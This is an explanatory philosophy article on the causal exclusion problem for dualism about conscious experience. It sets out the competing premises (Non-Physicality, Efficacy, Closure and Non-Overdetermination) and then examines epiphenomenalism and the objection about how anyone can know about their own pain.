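# The causal exclusion problem for dualism: Efficacy, Non-Overdetermination and Closure

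## Dualism about experience and the kinds of causation at issue

The causal exclusion problem in the philosophy of mind concerns how conscious experiences could affect behaviour if they are not physical. It is a problem for dualism, the view that experiences arise from physical states but are neither identical with those states nor grounded in them. An experience is a conscious state that there is something it is like to be in, such as a pain or a sensation of red. One state is grounded in another if it obtains wholly in virtue of the other, as a crowd is large in virtue of how many people are in it. People ordinarily assume that a pain in the toe makes them wince. But physical causes in the nerves, brain and muscles seem to be enough to produce the wince, and if the pain is something further, it is unclear what it could add.

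A large minority of philosophers favour dualism. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) cites a 2020 survey in which 22 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness. In the same survey, 51 per cent favoured materialism, also called physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical.

### What dualists hold about experience

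The classic dualist is René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher. He held that mind and body are two substances, meaning things that can exist on their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives a pumpkin as an example of a substance and contrasts it with a friendly smile, which needs a face. Descartes thought that bodies take up space and do not think, while minds think and take up no space. This view is called substance dualism, and it is roughly what people mean by a soul that outlives the body.

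Many recent dualists defend a more modest view, property dualism. Property dualists can hold that every substance is physical, but they think some physical things have both physical and non-physical properties. A brain, for example, has mass, temperature and electrical activity. The brain, or the person whose brain it is, also has the property of feeling a tickle, and property dualists deny that this property consists in any arrangement of the others. Substance dualism entails property dualism, since a non-physical mind would have non-physical properties, but the reverse does not hold. The exclusion problem arises for both views because it depends on whether a pain is itself physical, not on whether the pain belongs to a soul or to a brain.

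Philosophers sometimes use "property dualism" for a weaker claim, which is about vocabulary. No description from physics or chemistry could replace the word "hurricane", because hurricanes differ so much in their detailed make-up, yet each hurricane is nothing over and above its physical parts. A materialist can think that the word "pain" is like "hurricane" in this way. A dualist in the full sense thinks that a complete list of the physical facts about a person would leave out the pain.

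In *Dualism*, Gertler ties the notion of a physical fact to how physical scientists explain things. Chemists explain why an ice cube keeps its shape in a glass, while water takes the shape of the glass, by citing the structure of H2O molecules and how temperature affects the bonds between them. These are facts about structure and dynamics, and the behaviour of the ice follows from them. Gertler formulates dualism as the thesis that structure and dynamics neither constitute nor necessitate conscious experience.

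Defenders of dualism rely mainly on three arguments. In Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision, but has lived in a black-and-white room, learns something new on first seeing red. David Chalmers's zombie argument and Saul Kripke's modal argument start from the apparent possibility of a physical state occurring without the experience that normally accompanies it, or the reverse.

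### Psychophysical laws and zombies

Dualists explain the regular connection between pain and the brain by positing psychophysical laws, laws of nature that link physical states with experiences. A simplified example would be a law that a person feels pain whenever their C-fibres fire. (C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers use as a stand-in for whatever really underlies pain.) Chalmers hopes for a set of fundamental laws short enough to fit on the front of a T-shirt. Nobody has found such a set yet, and Saad (2025), in *A dualist theory of experience*, regards the demand for even a toy version as the most daunting challenge dualists face, ahead of the exclusion problem.

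Dualists generally think that such a law makes the link between brain and experience nomologically necessary but not metaphysically necessary, while physicalists think the link is metaphysically necessary. A link is nomologically necessary if it holds in every possible world that has our laws of nature, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. For example, a lump of iron dropped near the Earth's surface falls in any world with our laws if no other force acts on it, but it might float under different laws. A link is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world. The link between being a triangle and having three sides is an example, since no possible world contains a triangle with four sides.

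The stock illustration is the zombie, a creature physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Physicalists hold that zombies are impossible, because the physical facts determine which experiences there are, though some grant that zombies are conceivable. A dualist who believes in psychophysical laws thinks that zombies are possible, but only in worlds where those laws fail. Such a dualist need not suspect that other people are zombies, because the laws that give one person pain give it to anyone in the same physical state.

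Gertler argues that correlations between brain states and experiences cannot settle whether experiences are physical. If neuroscientists found that a certain pattern of neural firing accompanied pain in every creature they examined, the finding would fit physicalism, but it would fit equally well with a contingent law of nature linking the firing to nonphysical pain. We can observe only what happens in this world, and the dispute is partly about other possible worlds. Gertler compares this to a séance at which candles and an incantation always summon a ghost, which would not make the ghost physical.

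The possibility of zombies does not show that experiences have no effects. A zombie that steps on a nail could wince like anyone else, but its world has different laws, and its nerves may do alone what nerves in our world do only with the help of a pain. Dualists disagree about what experiences do in our world. Interactionists hold that experiences both have physical causes and cause physical events. Epiphenomenalists accept the physical causes but deny the physical effects. Parallelists deny causation in both directions, so they must explain why mind and body stay coordinated. Gottfried Leibniz compared the two to clocks that God had set in advance to chime together.

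### One effect, two causes

A sufficient cause is enough, in the circumstances, to bring about its effect. Striking a match is sufficient for a flame when the match is dry and the room contains oxygen, but not in a vacuum. Saad distinguishes sufficient causation from nomic sufficiency, where a state and the laws of nature together entail an event, whether or not the state causes it.

An effect can have many sufficient causes without any problem if each leads to the next. When somebody stubs a toe, signals travel up the leg, neurons fire, and muscles contract. Each stage may be sufficient for the wince, but only by causing the stage after it. The exclusion problem concerns cases where two causes are present at once and neither seems to work through the other.

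Suppose that two marksmen fire at the same man and both bullets strike his heart at the same instant, either of them fatal. His death is overdetermined, because it has two distinct causes at once, each of which would have been enough alone. He would have lived only if both marksmen had held their fire. It is open to dispute whether each event in such a case is a cause, or only the two together. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, considers two rocks that shatter a window together and argues that each throw is a cause. A dualist who wants to say that a pain and a brain state overdetermine a wince needs this view to be true, because otherwise the pain would only be part of a collective cause, not a cause in its own right.

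Joint causation is different. In Saad's example, an anvil and a brick sit on one scale. If the anvil weighs 50 kilograms and the brick three, together they cause a reading of 53, which neither would have produced alone. The choice of effect matters, because either object alone would have been enough to move the needle off zero.

Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. This is a case of preemption, because the major's order causes the advance and prevents the sergeant's order from causing it. Either order alone would have caused the soldiers to advance.

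So the soldiers would still have advanced if either officer had been silent, just as the man would still have died if either marksman had held his fire. Asking what would have happened without each cause is enough to pick out the anvil and the brick, but not to distinguish the officers from the marksmen. Those two cases differ in what actually happened, since both bullets killed the man but only one order moved the troops.

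That sort of claim is easier to support in some cases than in others. If one rock breaks a window before a second rock gets there, the second clearly did not break it. In *Causation As Influence*, David Lewis (2000) recalls that he used to think all preemption worked this way, with something cutting short the chain of events that would have led from the preempted cause to the effect. The case of the two officers is one of his reasons for abandoning that view. The soldiers hear the sergeant's order, but it counts for less than the major's. Schaffer named this kind of preemption "trumping". Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, replies that trumping is not a new kind of causation, and that reflection on it gives reason to redraw the line between preemption and overdetermination. A dualist who claims that pain trumps the brain state, as the major's order trumps the sergeant's, faces the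 same dispute.

### Production and dependence

Philosophers understand causation in two broad ways. On the first, a cause produces its effect through a process that runs from one to the other, as when a pool ball passes its momentum to the ball it hits. Theories that treat causation as a transfer of energy are of this type. On the second, an effect depends on its cause. In the simplest version, this means that the effect would not have happened if the cause had not. The best-known theory of this type is Lewis's, published in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he later revised it in response to doubts about how it treated preemption.

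The two ideas usually agree, but not always. When a gardener goes on holiday and the plants die, their death depends on the failure to water them, yet no energy passed from the failure to the plants. In the case of the two officers, the major's order moved the troops, but the advance did not depend on it, since the sergeant's order would have had the same result. A finer sort of dependence does distinguish the officers. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but if the sergeant had shouted it while the major shouted "Advance!", they would still have advanced.

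Which idea is right matters a good deal for experiences. If causing is producing, and a brain state is enough to produce a wince, there seems to be nothing left for a pain to contribute. If causing is only dependence, the question is whether the wince would have happened without the pain, and it is much less obvious that the brain state and the pain compete as causes.

### Elisabeth's question

The exclusion problem is easy to confuse with an older one. On 6 May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul that is only a thinking substance can move the bodily spirits, which were supposed to carry its commands to the limbs. She argued that how a thing moves depends on how much it is pushed, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of whatever pushes it (Descartes and Elisabeth 2017, *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth*, modernised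 text). The first two require contact, and the third requires that the pusher take up space. On Descartes's view, the soul takes up no space, and Elisabeth could not see how something immaterial could touch anything.

Descartes answered that Elisabeth was modelling the soul's action on the way one body pushes another, when the union of soul and body has a basic notion of its own. He compared the soul's action to that of weight, which people used to think of as a quality that carries a rock towards the centre of the earth. They had no trouble conceiving this, though nobody imagined one surface pressing against another. Elisabeth replied in June that Descartes himself held this idea of weight to be false, so she did not see why it should persuade her that an immaterial thing can push a body. She would find it easier to concede matter and extension to the soul. In his next letter, Descartes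 recommended ordinary life and conversation, rather than metaphysical meditation, as the way to grasp the union.

Elisabeth had the stronger argument in that exchange, but her premise is now hard to defend, because physicists recognise causal relations that involve no pushing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) draws a more general principle from her letter, that any causal relation needs a nexus connecting cause and effect, and notes that philosophers in David Hume's tradition have criticised the very notion of a nexus. If causation is a matter of dependence, an immaterial decision can cause an arm to rise as long as the arm would have stayed down without it. Saad thinks dualists can meet this older challenge with almost any available theory of causation.

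None of this bears on the exclusion problem. Even if an immaterial mind can move matter, the brain activity just before the arm goes up still seems sufficient to raise it, so it is hard to see what the mind contributes. The two problems also affect different views. Elisabeth's question concerns influence in both directions, and she was equally puzzled that a vapour in the body could rob a soul of its power to reason. Epiphenomenalists hold that brains cause pains, so they still have to answer her, but they avoid the exclusion problem because they deny that experiences have physical effects. Property dualists are better placed to answer her, because on their view the thing that has the pain can be a brain, which has a location and a surface like any other body. This does not help them with exclusion, because the pain is still distinct from the firing of the neurons.

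## How the constraints contradict one another if experiences are non-physical

It is not a contradiction to hold that a brain state is enough to produce a wince and that a non-physical pain produces it too. The contradiction needs further premises. Saad sets out four claims that cannot all be true:

- Non-Physicality: every experience is non-physical.
- Efficacy: experiences generally occur at times and cause physical events.
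- Closure: if something causes a physical event at a time *t*, the event has a sufficient physical cause at *t*, and this cause belongs to the event's ancestry of immediate sufficient physical causes.
- Non-Overdetermination: the effects of experiences do not generally have a non-physical cause together with a concurrent cause from their ancestries of immediate sufficient physical causes.

Dualists are committed to Non-Physicality, and most people believe Efficacy before they do any philosophy. The usual case for Closure is that physicists and neuroscientists have regularly found physical causes for the effects they study and have never needed any others. Many philosophers find Non-Overdetermination plausible, though Saad notes that they disagree about why and often don't give their reasons.

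Suppose that someone stubs a toe, feels a pain at noon and winces a moment later. The contradiction arises as follows.

1. The pain occurs at noon and causes the wince. (This is an ordinary instance of Efficacy.)
2. The pain is non-physical. (Non-Physicality)
3. The wince is a physical event, and something causes it at noon, namely the pain. So the wince has a sufficient physical cause at noon, which belongs to its ancestry of immediate sufficient physical causes. Call this cause N. (Closure)
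4. N is physical and the pain is not, so N and the pain are two causes and not one. (From 2 and 3)
5. The wince therefore has a non-physical cause together with a concurrent cause from its ancestry. (From 1 to 4)
6. Nothing in this reasoning depends on the choice of a pain or a wince. Experiences generally have physical effects, and each of those effects has two causes in the same way. (Efficacy, Non-Physicality and Closure)
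7. But the effects of experiences do not generally have two causes in this way. (Non-Overdetermination)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Closure alone would not produce this contradiction because, as Árnadóttir and Crane point out in *There is no Exclusion Problem*, a physical cause can be sufficient for a bodily movement even if the movement always has a non-physical cause as well. A stronger principle, on which physical events have only physical causes, would directly contradict lines 1 and 2 and make Non-Overdetermination unnecessary. But nobody who believed in non-physical causes of behaviour would accept this principle, and Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, thinks it is a bad place to start.

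### Ancestries and the word "generally"

Closure includes the part about ancestry because a simpler version would let the dualist avoid the contradiction. Garcia (2014), in *Closing in on Causal Closure*, explains why, using an observation by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. Suppose a brain event causes a pain, and the pain causes a grimace. If a cause of a cause is itself a cause, the brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the grimace, even though it causes the grimace only through the pain. The dualist could then accept that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, and still say that a non-physical pain is needed to cause the grimace and does not overdetermine it.

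Requiring a physical cause at the same time as the pain may not be enough, because some philosophers think that a cause can be simultaneous with its effect. If they are right, a brain event could instantly cause a pain, which instantly causes another brain event, which then causes the grimace. The grimace would then have a sufficient physical cause at the time of the pain, and the pain would still be a link in the chain.

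Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, closes this gap by requiring a physical cause that is both sufficient and immediate. A sufficient cause needs no non-physical partner to produce the effect, and an immediate cause does not work through a non-physical intermediary.

The immediate cause of a wince is an event in the facial muscles, which happens slightly after the pain. To find a physical cause concurrent with the pain, one has to trace the causes back from the muscles through the nerves to the brain. All of these causes belong to the wince's ancestry, which includes only causes linked to the wince by an entirely physical chain. The ancestry is like a maternal line, which excludes a person's father's mother because she is related to them through a man. A brain event that causes a wince only by way of a non-physical pain is likewise excluded, even though it is a physical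 cause of the wince. Non-Overdetermination allows the wince to have both the pain and this brain event as causes, because the brain event acts through the pain and so does not compete with it.

The word "generally" in Efficacy allows for experiences that have no physical effects, such as a faint tingle that someone forgets at once. In Non-Overdetermination, it allows for coincidences. Jaegwon Kim accepted that faulty wiring and a lightning strike could each be sufficient for the same fire, but he found the idea that every action has two such causes "at best extremely odd." *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley 2000) adopts Ned Block's suggestion that Kim objects only to systematic overdetermination. A ban on systematic overdetermination is easier to believe than a ban on all of it, but it must be combined with a fairly strong version of Efficacy. If only a handful of experiences had physical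 effects, the dualist could dismiss the few resulting cases of overdetermination as accidents.

Kroedel (2020), in *The Exclusion Problem*, derives the contradiction without these refinements. He starts from looser claims, including that some mental events have physical effects and that every physical event with a cause has a physical cause. He then has to add that the physical cause is presumably simultaneous with the mental one and that the case is presumably not rare, so he calls his claims inconsistent "or at least in tension". Saad avoids the first assumption by referring to a time in Closure and the second by including "generally" in Efficacy, but this makes his claims harder to take in.

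### Exclusion as a separate premise

Bennett derives the contradiction from five claims instead of four. The extra one is the exclusion principle, which she calls Exclusion.

| Saad | Bennett | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Physicality | Distinctness: mental properties, and perhaps mental events, are distinct from physical ones | Many physicalists accept Distinctness |
| Efficacy | Efficacy: mental events sometimes cause physical events, and sometimes do so in virtue of their mental properties | "Sometimes" replaces "generally", and properties matter as well as events |
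| Closure | Completeness: every physical occurrence has a sufficient physical cause | No mention of times or ancestries |
| Non-Overdetermination | Nonoverdetermination: the effects of mental causes are not systematically overdetermined. Exclusion: an effect has at most one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined | Bennett has two claims where Saad has one |

The phrase "in virtue of" in Bennett's version of Efficacy matters because an event can have a property that contributes nothing to its effects. Garcia mentions Fred Dretske's example of an opera singer who shatters a glass with a high C. The sound may have a meaning, but the glass would break whatever it meant. If pains caused winces in the same way, with how the pain felt contributing nothing, few people would think that Efficacy had been vindicated.

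The more important difference is that Saad's Non-Overdetermination, despite its name, does not contain the concept of overdetermination. It is the claim that experiences' effects do not generally have two concurrent causes of the kinds he describes. Bennett's Nonoverdetermination is the claim that these effects are not overdetermined in the way a death by firing squad is. She therefore needs Exclusion to get from an effect's having two sufficient causes to its being overdetermined in that way.

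Compatibilists about causes accept that a wince can have two sufficient causes, a pain and a brain state, but deny that this makes it overdetermined. They might compare the wince to a bruise caused by a clay statue falling on someone's foot. The statue is sufficient to cause the bruise, and so is the lump of clay. If the two are distinct, as many philosophers believe, the bruise has two sufficient causes, but it is not overdetermined in the way that a death from two bullets is. Compatibilists might think that a pain and a brain state are related closely enough for the same to be true of the wince. On Bennett's version of the problem, they reject Exclusion and keep Nonoverdetermination. Saad's version has no separate Exclusion to reject, so they have to reject Non-Overdetermination, even though they deny that the wince is overdetermined.

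Philosophers who use Saad's premises can mean two different things by "rejecting Non-Overdetermination." They may mean that every wince is overdetermined in the way a death by firing squad is, or that an effect can have two sufficient causes without this being a problem. Kroedel observes that philosophers often omit Exclusion or merge it with the ban on overdetermination, and he treats it as a tacit assumption of arguments that leave it out. He also considers the strategy of defending Exclusion by defining overdetermination as having several causes. This makes Exclusion true by definition, but a compatibilist can then ask what is wrong with overdetermination in this weak sense.

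Bennett's list is better here because it treats whether the wince has two sufficient causes and whether that would be bad as separate questions. Saad's premises give a tighter derivation, but an opponent of dualism who relies on them cannot support Non-Overdetermination just by pointing out that firing-squad cases are rare.

### How much the argument proves

Because the four claims are inconsistent, any three of them imply that the fourth is false. An opponent of dualism will assume Efficacy, Closure and Non-Overdetermination, and conclude that Non-Physicality is false. But Non-Physicality is a claim about every experience, so if it is false, it follows only that some experiences are physical, not that all are.

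Saad (2024), in *Grounding Causal Closure or Something Near Enough*, describes this problem using simpler premises. The premises are that every physical effect has a physical cause, that no physical event has both a physical and a non-physical cause, and that some mental events cause physical events. They imply that those mental events are physical, but they imply nothing about other mental events. A pain that makes someone wince would have to be physical, but a tingle that affected nothing could be non-physical. If it were, physicalism would be false even though all the premises were true.

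One way to make the argument valid is to assume that every mental event has a physical effect. Saad does this for simplicity, but he admits that the weaker assumption, that at least some do, is more plausible. The alternative is to keep the weaker assumption and add a premise, either that if some mental events have physical effects, all of them do, or that if some mental events are physical, all of them are. The second premise has some support, because it would be strange if pains were physical and tingles were not, and Jackson's knowledge argument and Chalmers's zombie argument seem to apply equally to both. Still, it is a claim about how uniform experiences are, and no discovery about the causes of winces would establish it.

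The premises with "generally" in them prove a little more than that one experience is physical. If the effects of experiences always have a physical cause, and do not generally have a non-physical one as well, then experiences with physical effects cannot generally be non-physical. But the conclusion still covers only experiences that have effects. Árnadóttir and Crane likewise conclude only that mental causes are identical to some physical causes, which leaves open whether some mental events cause nothing. Papineau makes the same point about mathematical and moral facts, which arguably have no physical effects. If they have none, Closure gives no reason to think that they are physical. Epiphenomenalists hold that no experience has physical effects either.

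### Two uses of the argument

The problem began as one about explanation. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) considered a neurophysiological theory that could explain and predict every movement of a human body except those caused by outside forces. He argued that if such a theory were true, people's intentions could not explain what they do. When a man climbs a ladder to fetch his hat, for instance, the theory would connect his movements with chemical changes in his tissues without mentioning that he wanted the hat.

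In 1989, Kim reopened the question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. He thought that behaviour could have both a physiological explanation and one in terms of beliefs and goals, but that the two could not both be complete and independent of each other. He later moved from explanations to causes, and by 2005, according to Árnadóttir and Crane, his principle was that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause occurring at the same time unless it is genuinely overdetermined.

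Árnadóttir and Crane reject this principle, but they think Kim was right to move from explanations to causes, since one event can have any number of true explanations. The word "complete" was also hard to define. Beakley considers counting everything that contributes to an effect as part of its complete cause. An effect could then have only one complete cause, but this would be trivial, and even an interactionist who believed in souls could accept it. Beakley concludes that a complete cause has to be a sufficient one. The principle is then substantial enough to conflict with some views, but it also needs a defence.

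Philosophers have used the argument against two opponents, and Bennett thinks it is important not to confuse them. Papineau uses it to defend physicalism against dualism. He starts from the fact that thoughts have physical effects, such as the patterns that appear on a screen when someone types. If Closure is true, those effects already have physical causes. Papineau thinks we would then need to explain why a separate mental cause was always present too, so he concludes that thoughts are not fully distinct from the physical.

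Kim uses the argument to defend reductive physicalism, which identifies mental properties with physical ones, against non-reductive physicalism. Non-reductive physicalists reject this identity because they think that creatures with very different bodies can share a property such as being in pain, but they agree that the physical facts metaphysically necessitate the mental ones. According to Kroedel, Kim thinks that the exclusion problem forces them to deny that the mental has any effects, and that this reduces their position to absurdity. Papineau is more lenient and allows that a pain may be distinct from its physical basis as long as the basis metaphysically guarantees it, because it is then no mystery why the two causes occur together.

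Versions of the argument have different targets, which are not always obvious. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, builds non-reductive physicalism into the problem, since one of his jointly inconsistent claims is that physical properties metaphysically necessitate mental ones. Dualists who believe that zombies are possible reject that claim, but this does not help them, because the derivation from Saad's four claims does not use it. Menzies, in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, discusses a simpler argument from Closure, which he distinguishes from Kim's. That argument concludes that every mental property is identical to a physical property, which would rule out both dualism and non-reductive physicalism.

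It is uncertain whom Kim was arguing against. Bennett quotes a 2005 passage in which Kim calls a metaphysically necessary connection between mind and body "essentially a reductionist view". If he used "reductionist" that way, the "non-reductive physicalists" he was attacking may have been property dualists.

Bennett is a physicalist and would like the argument to refute dualism without also refuting non-reductive physicalism. She does not claim that it does, because dualists can consistently deny Completeness. Descartes denied it, but many recent property dualists, including Chalmers, do not.

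### What a solution requires

Bennett argues that solving the exclusion problem requires showing either that one of the claims is false or that they are consistent after all. It does not require a theory of how minds move bodies or a defense of the remaining claims, so one need not prove Efficacy. She compares the mental to someone looking for work. Elisabeth's question about how minds move bodies concerns the candidate's qualifications, whereas the exclusion problem is that there are no vacancies, however well qualified the candidate may be.

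Epiphenomenalists can therefore solve the problem without any account of how experiences produce physical effects. But anyone who rejects one of the claims must also explain why it is false. Bennett thinks that compatibilists, for example, must explain why Exclusion fails.

Some people escape the problem by giving up Non-Physicality, which means giving up dualism. There are three main ways to do this.

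Identity theorists think the pain is identical to N. The wince then has one sufficient cause, which people can describe either as a pain or as the firing of certain neurons, and the derivation fails at line 2. One objection to the simplest version of this view is that an octopus might feel pain without having neurons of that kind. David Lewis replied that "pain" can refer to different physical states in different creatures, just as "the winning number" refers to different numbers in different draws.

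Non-reductive physicalists agree with the octopus objection. Many of them think that to be in pain is to have some physical property or other that plays a certain role, such as being caused by injury and leading to wincing. Whether they accept Non-Physicality depends on what "physical" means. Saad (2024) counts an event as physical if a physical event realises it, meaning that the occurrence of the physical event constitutes the occurrence of the other. In that sense, they reject Non-Physicality. But they accept Bennett's Distinctness, since they do not identify the pain with the neurons' firing. On her version of the problem, they therefore still have to reject something else, and Bennett recommends that they reject Exclusion.

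Russellian monists think that physics describes what matter does, such as how an electron responds to a magnetic field, but not what matter is like in itself. On one version of the view, the inner nature of matter consists of experience, or of something that amounts to experience when matter is arranged as a brain. A pain would then be part of what N is, rather than a further cause alongside N. This view gives up Non-Physicality only if "physical" covers the inner nature of matter as well as its behaviour.

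Epiphenomenalist dualists reject Efficacy, so they deny line 1. Interactionist dualists typically reject Closure, which removes the support for line 3. Overdeterminist dualists accept everything up to line 6 and reject Non-Overdetermination. A dualist could also try to reject Exclusion, as compatibilists do, but Bennett argues that only physicalists are entitled to do this. Saad suggests weakening Closure to Observational Closure, the claim that no possible experiment in physics or neuroscience could detect a violation of Closure.

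## Rejecting Efficacy: experiences without physical effects

Epiphenomenalists hold that when someone stubs a toe, a brain event causes both the pain and the wince. On their view, the pain has no physical effects, and it seems to cause the wince only because it reliably comes first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds one of the first explicit versions of this view in a 1755 book by the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet, who called the soul "a mere spectator of the movements of its body".

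### Huxley, Jackson and Chalmers

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave the view its best-known image in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), a lecture on Descartes's claim that animals are machines. Huxley agreed with this claim but thought Descartes was wrong to deny that animals are conscious. Part of his evidence came from damaged nervous systems. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord off from its brain and puts acid on its leg, the frog's foot still wipes the acid away. A man with a broken back may draw up his legs when someone tickles his feet, though he feels nothing. Movements that look purposeful can therefore happen without sensation. Huxley inferred that the nervous machinery alone causes such movements even when sensation is present. His conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, since a movement that can happen without pain may still be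 partly caused by pain on other occasions.

Huxley compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. The Spectator reported in November 1874 that he extended the comparison to people, whom he called "conscious automata". He thought people still had free will in the only intelligible sense, because they can often do as they like. The comparison is imperfect because a whistle uses some of the engine's steam. William James, who rejected the view, preferred the image of a shadow, which has no effect on the steps of the traveller it accompanies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) quotes both images.

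In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) defends a narrower claim about qualia, the ways experiences feel, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the itchiness of an itch. He argues only that one can reasonably hold that the hurtfulness of pains makes no difference to the physical world, not that pains have no effects. On this view, a pain could cause a wince without its hurtfulness contributing, just as an opera singer's high C can shatter a glass without the meaning of the word she sings contributing. Jackson allows that qualia may affect other mental states, and he thinks our awareness of qualia suggests that they do.

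Many people find it obvious that the hurtfulness of pain makes us avoid it. Jackson replies that a theory can overturn any impression that one event causes another by showing that both have the same cause. In a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to make the image of John Wayne's head jerk, but the film and the projector cause both. With pain, a person who touches a hot stove may pull the hand away before feeling anything, in which case the pain cannot have caused the movement. Such cases make the impression that pain causes us to withdraw less trustworthy, though they do not show that it never does.

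The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked participants to make an unplanned movement whenever they felt the urge to, and to use a clock to report when the urge came. He found that a brain signal, the readiness potential, began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many have concluded that the urge comes too late to start the movement, though Libet thought there might still be time to consciously veto it. Even if they are right, this does not establish epiphenomenalism. The participants' reports were also physical events, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the urges did not help to cause them.

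Chalmers leans towards epiphenomenalism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) because he accepts Closure and thinks that zombies are possible. But *Dualism and its place in a philosophical structure for psychiatry* quotes him as writing, "I do not describe my view as epiphenomenalism". He is open to experience being causally irrelevant, but he thinks that whether it is depends on unsettled questions about causation and matter. If causation were only regular succession, for example, pains would cause winces because winces regularly follow them. If Russellian monism is true, experience may have a causal role as part of the inner nature of matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers's sympathy for Russellian monism has grown since 1996.

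William S. Robinson, who wrote that encyclopedia entry, is the most persistent recent defender of epiphenomenalism. Brie Gertler's *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism* (2019) also defends it against some of the standard objections.

### How the view keeps the other two claims

If the pain does not cause the wince, the wince has only one sufficient cause at noon, the brain event, so it is not overdetermined. The brain event can still cause the pain without violating Closure, which allows physical events to have non-physical effects.

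Robinson's entry adds an argument that goes back to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. Even a simple sensation accompanies a very complicated set of nerve processes, and the causes of behaviour are complicated nerve processes too. If the sensation helped to cause behaviour, something simple would have to produce something much more complex, even though complex neural events that could produce it were already there. This adds little to the case from Closure, because a simple event can have complex effects if the machinery is already complex, as when pressing a switch starts an assembly line.

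A dualist also needs laws that specify what, if anything, experiences cause, and these are easier for an epiphenomenalist to supply. Saad notes that epiphenomenalists can posit a fundamental law that no experience causes anything. He calls this law degenerate, but it is complete, whereas an interactionist has to specify which experiences cause which effects.

Epiphenomenalists reject Efficacy, which most people would be very reluctant to give up. On this view, nobody has ever taken an aspirin because of how a headache felt. Epiphenomenalists can still distinguish raising an arm from having someone else lift it, since the two movements involve different brain states, which can cause different experiences. But they must deny that the feeling of effort ever raises the arm.

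### If pain causes nothing, how does anyone know about it?

Suppose a woman says, "I am in terrible pain." If epiphenomenalism is true, the pain did not make her say it, and it seems that she would have said it even if she had felt nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as the most powerful reason for rejecting the view. The argument has two premises besides epiphenomenalism itself:

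1. The woman knows that she is in pain only if the pain causes her belief that she is in pain.
2. That belief has physical effects, such as her saying so.
3. So if she knows that she is in pain, the pain has physical effects, by way of the belief. (From 1 and 2)
4. Pains have no physical effects. (Epiphenomenalism)
5. So she does not know that she is in pain. (From 3 and 4)

An epiphenomenalist could reject premise 2 and say that beliefs about pain have no physical effects either. The woman might then know that she was in pain, but her knowledge would play no part in causing what she said.

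If the argument is sound, it also undermines the reasons for accepting epiphenomenalism, because those reasons begin with what people know about their own experiences. A zombie could write the same defence of epiphenomenalism as a conscious philosopher, but everything it wrote about its own pains would be false. Philosophers call the general difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

Premise 1 is doubtful as a general rule about knowledge. Someone who puts a kettle on a hot stove can know that it will boil, although the boiling has not happened yet and so cannot have caused the belief. Putting the kettle on the stove causes both the belief and the boiling. Epiphenomenalists can say that we know about our pain in a similar way, since on their view one brain event causes both the pain and the belief about it.

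Robinson defends this common-cause reply by comparing two accounts of the same report. On the interactionist's account, a brain event causes a pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and the second causes a third, which leads the woman to speak. On the epiphenomenalist's account, the first brain event causes both the pain and the second brain event, and the rest is the same. The pain does not directly cause the third brain event on either account, yet interactionists think that the third event can convey knowledge of the pain. Robinson argues that it can do so because it would not be occurring unless the pain had recently occurred. That is true on both accounts, so epiphenomenalists have as good a claim to the knowledge as interactionists do. Interactionists can insist that the indirect causal link matters in its own right, but Robinson thinks it matters only because it guarantees that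 the pain occurred.

If a smoke detector sets off a bell in the hall and a light in the kitchen, someone in the kitchen who sees the light can know that the bell is ringing, although the bell does not cause the light. But she needs some reason to think that the detector is connected to both, which she could have got by going into the hall and listening. An epiphenomenalist who wants to check that brain events of a certain kind come with pains has to rely on memories of past pains, but she holds that those pains did not cause the memories.

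Michael Pauen asked in 2006 what evidence epiphenomenalists have that psychophysical laws hold in our world, since they admit that there are possible worlds with our physical laws and no psychophysical ones. He grants that people know what they are experiencing at each moment, but argues that their memories might record experiences that never happened, and that nobody can establish a law without relying on memory. Alexander Staudacher replied the same year that this is like asking someone to prove that she is not a brain in a vat, a question nobody expects physicists to settle before they study tables and chairs. Robinson adds that physicalists face a similar challenge. It is conceivable that an experience is identical with a neural property combined with a phase of the moon, while memories depend on the neural property alone, and no memory could rule this out.

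Staudacher's reply seems right, though limited. If the psychophysical laws hold, people's memories of their pains are generally accurate, so epiphenomenalism does not imply that those memories are mistaken. Epiphenomenalists cannot prove to a sceptic's satisfaction that the memories are accurate, but neither can their rivals.

Robinson also describes how a child could learn to report sensations correctly. Adults say "red" when the child sees red things. The child's brain responds to both the colour and the word, and comes to link the two responses. The brain events that red things produce also cause sensations of red, and after enough training they make the child say "red". So in normal conditions the report matches the sensation, even though the sensation does not help cause it.

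Chalmers instead holds that people are directly acquainted with their experiences and need no causal process to know about them. On his view, an experience partly constitutes a belief about that experience and also justifies it. A zombie twin could say the same words for the same physical reasons, but it would lack this justification because it would lack the experience. Yetter-Chappell (2022) likewise argues that epiphenomenalists can escape the paradox if they do not treat the person who makes the judgment as purely physical.

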